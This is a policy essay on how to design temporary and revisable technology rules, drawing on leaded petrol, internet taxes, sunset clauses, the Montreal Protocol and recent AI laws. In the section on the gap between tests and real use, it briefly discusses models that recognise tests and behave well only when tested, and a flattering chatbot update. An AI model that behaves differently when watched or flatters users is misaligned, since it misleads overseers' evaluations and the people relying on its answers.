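Congress did ask for evidence. The commission reported in 2000 but could not reach the two-thirds majority the Act required for a formal recommendation. In 2004 Congress told its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, to study how the ban affected state revenue and the spread of broadband. The office found in 2006 that taxes on access had at most a weak effect on whether households subscribed.

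The Act unintentionally created a comparison group. It let thirteen states that already taxed internet access continue, so researchers could compare them with states that could not start. Seven of the thirteen still taxed access in 2016.

None of this seems to have influenced the final decision much. The Congressional Research Service cited an estimate that the ban could cost states and localities up to $6.5 billion a year, and a survey in which only about 6 percent of people who stayed offline blamed the price of access. Legislators may still have been right to make the ban permanent, since cheaper internet access has other benefits and voters like it. But each time the ban was due to expire, they had to choose between another extension and what opponents could call a new tax. The three-year pause became permanent because ending it was unpopular, and the studies had no formal part in the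 decision.

### What a waiting period needs

These cases suggest five things to settle before a waiting period starts: a question, a duty to supply data, a budget, a named judge and a default for when the time runs out.

| | Leaded petrol | Spaceflight | Internet tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Clear in 1925, but limited to about two years of exposure | When is the industry ready for rules? No agreed test | Added in 2004, six years after the ban began |
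| Duty to supply data | None after 1926 | FAA reports from 2015; companies shared lessons voluntarily | One commission and an order to the auditor |
| Budget | Public until 1926, then the industry's | Public | Public |
| Judge | A committee that disbanded | Congress, free to ignore its advisers | Congress, free to ignore its auditor |
| Default at expiry | Sales continued | FAA may propose rules, but Congress moved the date | States may tax, but Congress moved the date and then abolished it |

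A study should be able to answer the question within the waiting period. "Is this technology safe?" is too broad, but a study could have answered "Do garage workers who handle leaded petrol for five years have more nerve damage than those who don't?" If the answer needs ten years, a three-year period will almost certainly end in an extension, so officials should choose an earlier sign of the same harm.

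Whoever can observe the harm, usually the company, should have to provide the data. The money for research should come from somewhere else, or at least pass through a public body that chooses the researchers. Ethyl paid for Kehoe's studies, which didn't make them worthless, but for decades hardly anyone had the money to check them.

The judge should be someone who gains nothing from either answer and has to publish a finding by a set date. Legislators will often insist on keeping the final decision, but they can still require themselves to wait for the judge's report before voting on an extension. That would at least make the report embarrassing to ignore.

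The default matters because evidence often arrives late or not at all. It should disfavor whoever controls the evidence. If companies hold the data and the wait suspends rules, the rules should take effect unless the companies supply what the law requires. If the wait suspends a product and the government is doing the research, the suspension should end unless the government reports in time. A legislature can always change the default later, as Congress repeatedly did, so the waiting period must also rely on the other four items.

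Some temporary measures do end. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for certain experiments that could make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more dangerous. It commissioned a study of the risks and benefits, asked a standing advisory board for recommendations, and lifted the pause in December 2017 when it adopted a new review process. Scientists still argue about whether that process was any good, but the government used the pause to study a specific question, and the pause lasted only three years.

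### What companies can report

For AI, disclosure duties are the least burdensome way to get information, because companies have already written much of what a government would ask for. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models. Required disclosures reveal test results, known faults and planned safeguards. The main drawbacks are the staff time they take and some risk of helping rivals or attackers, which redaction can reduce.

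Disclosure reveals only what a company chose to measure, and two companies may measure the same thing differently. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 20 percent of attempts. A company that allows one attempt reports 20 percent, while a company that allows ten independent attempts and counts any success reports 89 percent for the same model. A disclosure law therefore needs to specify the format, or readers will be comparing testing methods rather than models.

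Incident reporting reveals harms and near misses that nobody thought to test for. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. Both laws cover only very serious events at the largest developers, so they would miss most of the ordinary harm that an AI tutor or medical adviser might do.

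A raw count of incidents can also be misleading. If one chatbot has 40 reported injuries among 2 million users and another has 10 among 100,000, the second has a quarter of the reports but five times the injury rate. Officials need to know how many people use each system and how hard each company looks for harm, since a careful company will find more. *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (Esmer and Ozel, 2026) calls for a standard system to track AI's harms, with independent verification. An auditor could then check whether a company with few reports had stopped looking.

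Reporting usually fails because people fear punishment. American aviation has dealt with this since 1976 by having pilots send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to fine them. An AI version could collect confidential reports of near misses while still requiring companies to report injuries to a regulator. The drawback is that officials will sometimes learn about negligence they can't punish.

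### The gap between tests and use

Testing before release is the only tool that can reveal a danger before the public is exposed to it, but it also gives the most misleading reassurance. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how a model performs on tests and how useful or risky it is in practice.

A test contains a fixed set of tasks, while users bring new ones. Popular tests also become less informative over time, because once most models score close to the maximum, the test no longer separates a safer model from a more dangerous one. Developers also use red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Red teams can adapt to the model they are testing, but their results depend on who is on the team, how many attempts they make and what tools the model has. Bengio and colleagues stress that a red team's failure to find a risk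 doesn't mean that the risk is low.

Models that can recognise a test are a harder problem. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests and always behaves well in those. Testers would measure a rate of 0.2 percent, a tenth of the true figure. Running more tests of the same kind would make them more confident in their estimate without correcting the error.

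The gap can also make a model look more capable than it is. Bengio and colleagues find that tests often overstate a model's practical usefulness, because real work is messier than a test question. Tests could also overstate some dangerous abilities, since answering questions about a weapon is easier than building one. So officials can't correct for the gap by assuming every risk is worse than it looks.

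The gap can arise without any deception by the model, as it did with the flattering update to GPT-4o that OpenAI had to withdraw. OpenAI later explained that the update had done well in its standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update. The trial probably didn't reveal the problem because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people like flattery.

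Field tests can narrow the gap by replacing artificial test questions with the kind of cases the model will actually handle. For example, a hospital can run a medical model on real cases without showing its advice to doctors, then compare the advice with what happened to the patients. This takes months of staff time and can't show how doctors would behave once they relied on the tool.

### Staged release and outside researchers

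In a staged release, a company gives a system to a few people first and widens access as it learns. The company can see how real users behave while it can still withdraw the system, but everyone else waits longer for the benefits. Staged release works badly if the first users are unlike later users. For example, a company will learn little about how a chatbot affects lonely teenagers if its first users are software engineers who volunteered to try it.

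A developer can even stage the publication of weights by releasing smaller models first. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four sizes over nine months, and reported no strong evidence of misuse before it released the largest. The experiment was sensible, but nine months without visible misuse of weaker models was only mild evidence that the strongest one wouldn't be misused.

Each stage also needs its own stopping condition. A company that widens access every month unless something goes badly wrong is doing an ordinary launch at a slower pace.

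Outside researchers can ask questions that a company would rather not ask. For example, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's own risk assessment. Giving researchers access takes staff time and creates some risk of leaks, particularly if they need the model's weights or users' conversations. The larger problem is that companies usually decide who gets access and on what terms.

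The first government study of leaded petrol shows how such terms can affect a study. The US Bureau of Mines began it in 1923 with money from General Motors. According to Rosner and Markowitz, the bureau agreed in June 1924 to submit manuscripts to the company for comment, and two months later to submit them to Ethyl for "comment, criticism, and approval". That autumn the bureau announced that the public was in little danger. Critics at Harvard and Yale attacked both the experiments and their funding, so the Surgeon General had to start again with a new committee.

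An access rule for AI should therefore let a public body choose the researchers, and let them publish any findings after a short delay for fixing security flaws. The EU's Digital Services Act already does part of this for social media. Officials vet researchers, who can then get data from the largest platforms to study certain risks.

### What the UK's financial sandbox shows

A regulatory sandbox ought to combine many of these advantages, because the regulator watches real customers use a real product. The best-known sandbox opened in 2016, when Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting selected firms test new financial products on a limited number of customers.

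In *Inside the regulatory sandbox*, Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr and two colleagues, most of them economists at the Bank for International Settlements, compared firms that entered the sandbox with similar firms that had not. Entering increased the capital a firm raised by about 15 percent and its probability of raising any capital by about 50 percent. The paper suggests that the regulator's involvement gave investors more information about young firms and reduced the firms' legal uncertainty.

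This is decent evidence that the sandbox helped firms grow, which was one of its aims, but not that their products were safe. Investors invest because they expect a profit, and a loan that traps its customers can be very profitable. The regulator also chose which firms to admit, so investors may have treated admission as a mark of quality, whatever happened to customers afterwards. To learn about safety, researchers would have to compare customers' losses, complaints and debts with those of similar people who used ordinary products.

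Supervision also takes many skilled staff. If one official can properly watch five firms, a sandbox for 200 AI companies needs 40 officials who understand AI, and most governments would struggle to hire them. A sandbox without enough staff exempts companies from rules without teaching the public anything. Texas passed an AI law in 2025 that lets companies test a system for up to 36 months but at least requires them to send the state quarterly reports on its performance and risks. How much Texas learns will depend on whether anyone checks those reports against what users experienced.

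### Attempts to suspend state AI laws

Some members of Congress want a waiting period for AI regulation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. Republican lawmakers tried again that autumn, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, but failed to get the measure into the annual defence bill.

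In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has opposed every such federal move since and argues that no president or agency can erase a state's laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

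In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a shorter suspension, lasting three years. It would cover state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would also require OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind to be audited twice a year. A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

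By late September, News From The States judged in *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) that Congress was unlikely to pass a major AI measure before the November elections. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the election results could lead to a federal standard, but not to an end to differing state laws.

The ten-year version would have been a very poor waiting period. It didn't specify what should be learned during the decade, require data from the companies it freed or appoint anyone to judge the result. It included $500 million for the Commerce Department, but that money was for modernising the government's computer systems with AI. Ten years is also far too long for a technology that changes so quickly.

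The 2026 draft is considerably better because three years is closer to the time a serious study takes, and regular audits would give officials information they can't get now. But audits of four developers would mostly reveal how those companies manage risk, not whether state laws protect people or slow down useful products, which Congress would need to know when the three years ended. The history of the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which also began with a three-year term, is a reason to settle in advance who will answer that question and what happens if nobody does.

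Supporters of a suspension have a fair point that many state AI laws provide too little support for gathering data on whether they work, as Frazier (2026) argues in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*. He cites bills in Utah and Washington that would make companion chatbots remind users, sometimes every hour, that they are talking to an AI. Nobody knows whether the reminders help, and users may learn to ignore them along with more important warnings. Fifty states could try different rules and learn almost nothing if none of them measured the results.

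But that is an argument for attaching a data duty to state laws. Suspending them all would leave no states with active laws to compare with the rest. Congress could let existing state laws continue while blocking new ones, as it did with internet taxes. Researchers could then compare changes in, say, reported injuries or the number of new AI firms in states with and without a law. The comparison would be rough, because states that chose to regulate early differ from the rest in other ways, but it would still be better than having every state in the same position.

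### School bans in New York and Los Angeles

The two largest school districts in the United States suspended the technology instead. New York City announced a ban on pupils' use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students (*AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*, Education Week, September 2026).

There is still much to learn about how AI affects education. That November, Education Week described a Stanford review of 1,686 papers on AI in education (*Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple*). Only 52 of them, about 3 percent, could test cause and effect. In those studies, students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

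A district-wide ban won't fill the gap in evidence. If test scores rise in Los Angeles next year, the cause might be the moratorium, a new reading programme or better attendance. Pupils can also use AI at home, so it's unclear how much the ban changes their overall use. New York could compare its younger pupils with its high school pupils, whom its ban doesn't cover, but the two age groups differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be convincing.

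The Stanford review suggests a narrower question that a district could answer: does an AI tutor that explains and sets exercises, but does not write the answer, improve pupils' results when they later work without it? The district could keep its ban in most schools and choose by lottery which volunteer schools get the tutor. Suppose 100 pupils in each school take the test, and differences between schools account for 5 percent of the variation in scores after adjusting for earlier results. The trial would then need about 50 schools for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation, which teachers would consider substantial. Detecting an effect half that size would take about 190 schools, and New York has well over a thousand.

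The school board would have to pay for the tests and for an outside team to analyse them, and say in advance what result would end the ban. It should also decide what happens if the study fails. A fair default might be to let each school choose whether to allow AI after two years, since the district would by then have had a chance to study its effects. The lottery would expose some children to an unproven tool, and parents may object to that. Pupils in other districts that already allow AI bear the same risk, but nobody learns from it because those districts don't use a lottery or measure the results.

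## Writing a first rule that can be revised

A trial in fifty schools is useful only if the school board can still change its rule when the results arrive. That depends largely on how the drafters wrote the rule.

### A standard, a number or both

Drafters can write a broad standard, such as "take reasonable care", or an exact threshold, such as 10²⁶ training operations. A company can easily check whether it has passed a threshold, but thresholds go out of date. A standard lasts longer because what counts as reasonable care can change with the technology, but companies won't know exactly what it requires until judges have ruled on it.

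A law can combine a broad standard with a specific threshold. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has them. In ordinary cases, the threshold makes it clear which models are covered. If it stops being a good indicator of capability, officials can replace it without changing the law's purpose.

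Drafters also have to decide who can change the number. Changing most of the EU AI Act requires the full legislative procedure, but the European Commission (2025) says it can amend some parts itself, including the compute threshold and the list of high-risk uses. The Parliament and the Council of member governments then have three months to object, or six if they ask for more time. A power like this saves far more time on a technical definition that nobody outside the agency is following than on a change politicians are in a hurry to make. The EU's first major amendments to the Act, for example, took only about eight months from proposal to adoption.

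American drafters have to be more explicit, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear federal statutes. If Congress wants an agency to be able to change a threshold, it should write that power into the law in plain words.

### Sunset clauses and review clauses

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. A review clause requires someone to re-examine the rule but leaves it in force. With a sunset clause, the rule's supporters must win a vote to keep it, instead of its opponents having to win one to repeal it.

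Suppose three bodies must all agree to any new law, they decide independently, and each has a 70 percent chance of voting against a needless rule. Without a sunset clause, all three must vote to repeal the rule, which happens only 34 percent of the time. With a sunset clause, all three must vote to renew it, so it ends 97 percent of the time. But useful rules can lapse too. If each body has a 90 percent chance of renewing a useful rule, the rule still lapses 27 percent of the time. In the medical AI example, a 21 percent chance of losing a useful rule cancelled the whole advantage of acting early.

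A sunset clause suits a rule whose temporary loss would do little damage, but a review clause is safer for a rule against irreversible harm. Drafters can also make only part of a law expire, for example by ending a licensing requirement but keeping the duty to report injuries.

That arithmetic holds only if legislators judge each rule afresh, and often they don't. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire in 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It kept renewing the other two until March 2020, when they lapsed because the House, the Senate and the president could not agree on terms. Congress also renewed a tax credit for corporate research, created in 1981, more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. The credit may well have deserved to be permanent, but Congress usually renewed it for a year or two at a time,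 in bundles with dozens of other tax breaks, which left little room to study any of them.

In 1976 Colorado passed the first general sunset law, under which state agencies would close unless legislators renewed them. By 1981, 35 other states had passed similar laws. By 1990 about a dozen states had repealed or suspended theirs, partly because reviewing the agencies took so much staff time.

Frazier wants state AI laws to include sunset clauses and gather data on their own effects. The record suggests that the data matters more, because without evidence, legislators will repeat their old arguments when the law comes up for renewal.

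### Who may tighten, who may loosen, and on what data

Most laws use the same procedure to tighten a rule as to loosen it, but a mistake in one direction is often much easier to undo than a mistake in the other. If an agency wrongly delays the publication of a model's weights, it can allow publication later, but it can't undo a publication that it wrongly permitted. The agency should therefore be able to tighten its rule on publishing weights quickly, perhaps for six months at a time, and should need more evidence to loosen it. It could have more freedom to loosen a reporting duty if the main harm from keeping an unnecessary one is wasted paperwork.

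The EU AI Act's rules for revision favor caution. The Commission may add a use to the high-risk list if it is at least as risky as those already there. It may remove a use only if that use no longer poses a significant risk and removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. Amendments adopted in 2026 also let the Commission lift duties that duplicate other product-safety laws, but only where people stay equally well protected.

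The draft should also name the data that a review must use and the people who must supply it. If the clause only requires a review "in light of developments", the reviewers can choose their evidence after deciding what they want to find.

### How often governments plan to revise

Governments promise to revisit their rules much more often than they revisit them. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for American programmes that commit in advance to re-examining a rule and also work to produce new knowledge for that review, a combination they call planned adaptation. Only five of the 32 federal initiatives they assembled qualified. Of the 32, 19 came from agencies responsible for the environment, health and safety, 4 came from other agencies, and 9 applied across the government.

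For more than half of the 32 programmes, the researchers could not confirm that anyone had carried them out or that they had changed anything of substance. These included six promises to review an agency's rules every two, three or five years. Other programmes either changed rules without learning anything first or produced findings that led to no changes. For example, the federal road safety agency studied what its past rules had achieved, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used a study to adjust a rule.

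McCray and colleagues call their survey preliminary, and they found many of the cases by asking lawyers and officials, so five in 32 is not a reliable rate. If anything, it is too high, because people are more likely to remember the programmes that worked.

The five that qualified deal with air pollution, aircraft safety, drugs already on sale, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. Air pollution is the most developed case. Since 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had to review its limits on six common pollutants every five years. Its scientists summarise the research, and an outside committee checks the summary before policy officials consider changing the limit. The agency has often missed the deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued, but it has tightened some limits and relaxed others. Its rule on airborne particles first covered visible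 smoke, then particles under 10 micrometres, and later those under 2.5, as studies showed that the smallest ones did the most harm.

The scheduled reviews also attracted research money from Congress, which paid for a ten-year programme on particles to inform later reviews. That was probably money well spent, because controls on particles account for roughly two-thirds of the measured benefits of all federal regulation, according to estimates cited by McCray and colleagues. When officials present a rule as final, by contrast, scientists and their funders have little reason to study it further.

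In all five programmes, one body judges the evidence and another decides what to do about the rule. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes, while the Federal Aviation Administration certifies the aircraft. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors on DC-10 airliners failed in flight and critics accused the manufacturer, the regulator and the White House of resisting the board's advice. Authorities have adopted over 80 percent of the board's more than 10,000 recommendations.

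No agency in the survey had pushed enthusiastically for planned adaptation. Officials worried that they would look indecisive, and that reviewing old rules would use up the budget for writing new ones. Where planned adaptation exists, Congress or another outside body usually imposed it. So an AI law that only permits an agency to review its rules will probably lead to few reviews.

### Genetic engineering after 1974

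In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, producing recombinant DNA. Some feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to put off the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows they did. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk of each experiment.

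In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued guidelines that set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory bench to a sealed facility. The guidelines also required weakened bacteria for some experiments and banned a few others.

Evidence soon suggested that the precautions were excessive. In 1977 specialists meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, could not be turned by accident into a cause of epidemics. Two government scientists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, then tested one of the worst fears by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into the bacteria and exposing mice to them. They found the virus far less infectious in that form than on its own. The NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978, again in 1980 and several times after that. By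 the early 1980s most experiments no longer needed special approval.

The revisions came quickly because the NIH's director could make them, on the advice of a standing committee and after public notice. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on the subject in 1977 and 1978 but passed none, so there was no statute to amend. Starting with strict rules probably helped too, since officials could present each relaxation as the result of something learned. Critics fairly complained that the biologists who dominated the committee stood to gain from looser rules, and the government added more outsiders in 1978. But decades of experiments since have not caused the epidemic people feared, so the committee seems to have judged correctly.

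AI lacks most of these conditions. Many laboratories used the same strain of bacterium, which remained unchanged long enough for scientists to test it thoroughly, whereas a leading AI model may be out of date in a few months. The NIH could enforce its guidelines by withdrawing a grant, but AI developers spend investors' money. In 1974 nobody had a genetically engineered product to sell, so scientists who paused lost some time and perhaps a discovery, whereas an AI company that paused now could lose its place in the market.

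### The Montreal Protocol

The biologists' rules mostly became looser, but the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer became stricter. In September 1987, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them only to halve their use of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by about the end of the century and to freeze their use of three related chemicals called halons. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica two years earlier, but nobody had yet established what caused it.

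The negotiators expected to learn more, so they wrote a procedure for revising the limits. The parties had to reassess the limits in 1990 and at least every four years afterwards, using reports from panels of experts. If the science justified stricter limits on a chemical already in the treaty, they could make an "adjustment", by a two-thirds vote if they could not reach consensus. An adjustment bound every member about six months later, even those that had voted against it. Adding a new chemical took longer because it required an amendment, which each country had to ratify.

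By 1988 scientists had strong evidence that CFCs were responsible. In 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved that date up to 1996. Countries have phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals the treaty controls. In 2022 the treaty's scientific panel expected ozone to recover to 1980 levels by around 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

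The procedure helped, because ratifying each new limit separately could have taken years. But conditions were also unusually favorable. Scientists could measure both the chemicals and the damage, and all countries were observing the same atmosphere. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, announced in 1988 that it would stop. It expected to sell the substitutes, so stricter limits on the old chemicals could help its business. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund paid the costs of poorer members.

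As with CFCs, a few companies make the most advanced AI models. But there is no single measurement of AI's harm comparable to the thickness of the ozone layer, no harmless substitute that developers could profitably sell instead, and no treaty to adjust. Even the Montreal Protocol's procedure was never tested on loosening limits, which is harder than tightening them. If CFCs had turned out to be harmless, the companies that had built factories for the substitutes would have had a strong reason to oppose looser limits.

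### Drugs approved on a promise

Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has let companies sell some drugs for serious diseases based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour. In return for this accelerated approval, the company promises a further trial to confirm that patients live longer or feel better. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the drug.

Companies have often been slow to finish the trials they promised. The US health department's inspector general reported in 2022 that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals by then still had unfinished trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its planned completion date. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid had spent more than $18 billion in four years on drugs whose trials were overdue.

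Finished trials have given mixed results. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) examined 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, trials had shown that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life for 20 of the approvals (43 percent). The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, companies had withdrawn 10, and 7 were still undecided. So at least nine gained regular approval without trials showing either benefit, usually because the FDA had accepted another measure, such as how long the cancer took to grow.

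Withdrawing an approval can be slow even after clear evidence against it. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature births, in 2011. A large trial found no benefit in 2019, and the FDA proposed withdrawing the drug in 2020, but the manufacturer resisted. The drug left the market in April 2023.

Still, this was only a partial failure. Some patients with fatal diseases got effective drugs years earlier, and many approvals of useless drugs eventually ended. The mistake was to give companies approval before they had done the research. A company already selling a drug has little reason to hurry a trial that might end its sales, and patients have less reason to join a trial when they can get the drug from their doctor. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA require that a trial be under way before it grants approval, and gave it a faster way to withdraw approval.

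*Lessons of the Past* (Oye 2016) describes a more careful version called adaptive licensing. The regulator approves a drug early for a limited group of patients, follows them through registries and electronic health records, and changes the licence as results come in. A regulator could treat an AI medical adviser similarly, letting a few hospitals use it first and allowing wider sales only once the follow-up study had enrolled its patients.

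### The EU AI Act

The European Union planned for revision when it wrote the AI Act. Article 112 requires the European Commission to check every year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. The Commission must also report by August 2028 on whether the high-risk list needs new areas, and by August 2029 on the Act as a whole.

The 2028 reports must pay specific attention to the resources of national authorities, the fines they have imposed, the technical standards adopted and the number of companies entering the market. None of these shows whether the Act has prevented harm. The Commission must consider effects on health, safety and fundamental rights when it proposes amendments, but nobody has a clear duty to measure those effects.

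The first big revision came before any of those reports. Duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, were due to begin on August 2, 2026. An amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). It postponed those duties by 16 months, to December 2027, and the duties for AI built into regulated products by a year, to August 2028.

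The official reason for the delay was that companies lacked the technical standards, guidance and national authorities they needed to comply. That was true. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service has kept up to date, shows that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. The delay was therefore based partly on evidence about the EU's preparations. Nobody had learned whether the duties would protect job applicants, because no company had yet had to follow them.

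Political pressure also mattered. Philip Haynes, a professor of public policy writing in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, connects the changes to a growing debate about European competitiveness. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo had long thought the high-risk duties excessive, but in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) she calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real", since most of the duties she objects to will still take effect, only later.

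The delay will also make it harder to learn, because the August 2028 reports will be based on only eight months of experience with high-risk uses, instead of two years, and none with regulated products. The delay also enlarges a permanent exemption. A model of high-risk system that is on the market before the duties begin can stay there without meeting them, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Companies now have 16 more months to launch such systems.

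Evidence more directly affected another part of the same regulation. The Parliament and Council banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child abuse. They cited the widespread use of such tools since the Act became law, and the duty in Article 112 to keep the list of banned practices under review. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, 28 months after the Act itself. There was plenty of political pressure for the ban, but it came from a visible harm, and almost nobody wanted to defend the tools.

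### Colorado and California

Colorado has changed its AI law repeatedly, though no version has yet taken effect. In May 2024 Governor Jared Polis signed an act requiring companies that use AI in decisions about jobs, loans or housing to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. He had doubts and asked legislators to improve the act before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They could not agree how, and in August 2025 they postponed it to June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law, due to apply from January 2027, which relies mainly on telling people when an automated system has influenced a decision and letting them challenge the result.

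Pressure drove these changes much more than evidence did. Technology companies had lobbied against the act, and President Trump had criticised it specifically in his December 2025 order against state AI laws. Legislators heard predictions of its cost, but they had no results because no company had ever had to comply. For the same reason, Colorado has not learned whether the original duty would have reduced discrimination. The consultations may still have improved the drafting, since companies had complained that they could not tell what "reasonable care" meant, and a duty to send a notice is easier to understand.

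The Colorado case also shows that a law is easiest to change before it takes effect. No auditors yet depended on the act for income, no judge had interpreted it, and few companies had paid to comply. A long gap between passing a law and applying it keeps the chance of repeal high, and gives opponents more time to remove a law that might have worked.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to advise the legislature every year, starting by January 1, 2027, on whether to change the law's main definitions, including the compute threshold. The department must consider technical developments, scientific research and accepted standards. State officials will also publish a yearly summary of the safety incidents that companies report.

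Only the legislature can act on that advice. SB 53 also gives the department no right to see companies' training figures, so it may not be able to tell which capable models fall below the threshold.

The two bills to lower the threshold were introduced before the department's first advice was due. Kaplan's disclosure is hard to separate from lobbying because it came from Anthropic, which already wanted the lower threshold. That doesn't make it less true, but legislators should want the same figures from Anthropic's rivals before they settle on 10²⁵. The yearly review will matter more when AI is no longer in the news and nobody volunteers this information.

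### The White House Accord

The federal government has changed its approach the most, but it has placed the fewest binding requirements on companies. President Trump began his term by removing restrictions on AI. *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (Axios, 2026) reports that by May 2026 his White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models because they could find security flaws extraordinarily quickly. On June 2 he signed an order asking companies to show the government their models before release. Fortune (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but told reporters that the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled".

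New evidence about what the models could do evidently drove the change of direction, and industry pressure seems to have shaped the details. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days for the voluntary review, and the final one allowed 30. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico as calling this the industry's "latest victory".

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the president. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

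The September text had no dates, but officials and the companies agreed on some in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

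Dates are an improvement because they make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word. But a company could meet every one of them without anybody learning much, because the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A date for publishing the audit report would be more useful than a date for hiring the auditor.

The accord is a very easy first rule to revise, because the government and six companies can change it at a meeting, with no vote in Congress. For the same reason, a company could abandon it as easily as Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the terms binding. If it does, the companies' experience over the winter could show which terms are workable, provided someone outside the companies sees the results.

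### Whether people will obey a rule that may change

A company has less reason to comply with a rule it expects to disappear. Suppose a safeguard costs 10 to install and the fine for not having it is 3 a year. A company that expects the rule to last ten years will save money by installing the safeguard, because the fines would total 30, but one that expects the rule to last two years will skip the safeguard and pay 6. McCray and colleagues suspect that many companies would prefer a poorly designed rule to one that keeps changing and upsets their plans.

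*Business and Regulatory Responses to Artificial Intelligence* (Fenwick, Vermeulen and Corrales Compagnucci, 2018) goes too far for anyone planning a long investment when it urges regulators to give up their "fixation on finality and legal certainty" and treat every decision as provisional. Its main example, Britain's financial sandbox, suggests a better approach. Before each test began, the regulator settled its length (three to six months by default), the number of customers and the measures of success. Firms did not know what would happen after the test, but they knew when and how they would find out.

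A revisable rule can give companies certainty about how and when it may change. Officials might promise to change a threshold at most once a year, with six months' notice, and only after publishing their evidence. The Montreal Protocol's limits changed several times, and companies kept investing in substitutes because they could see the direction of the scientific findings and knew when the next decision would come. Legislators can also keep fines payable after a rule ends, so that a company gains nothing by waiting for repeal.

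The EU's postponement shows what can happen without such limits. Companies that ignored the August 2026 date saved money that others had spent early on preparing, so more companies will wait next time. Granting an extension at the last minute, for reasons that had been visible for over a year, also damages trust in later deadlines. Legislators could have tied the date to the standards from the beginning, so that the duties would start, say, 12 months after the standards were published and no later than a fixed final date.

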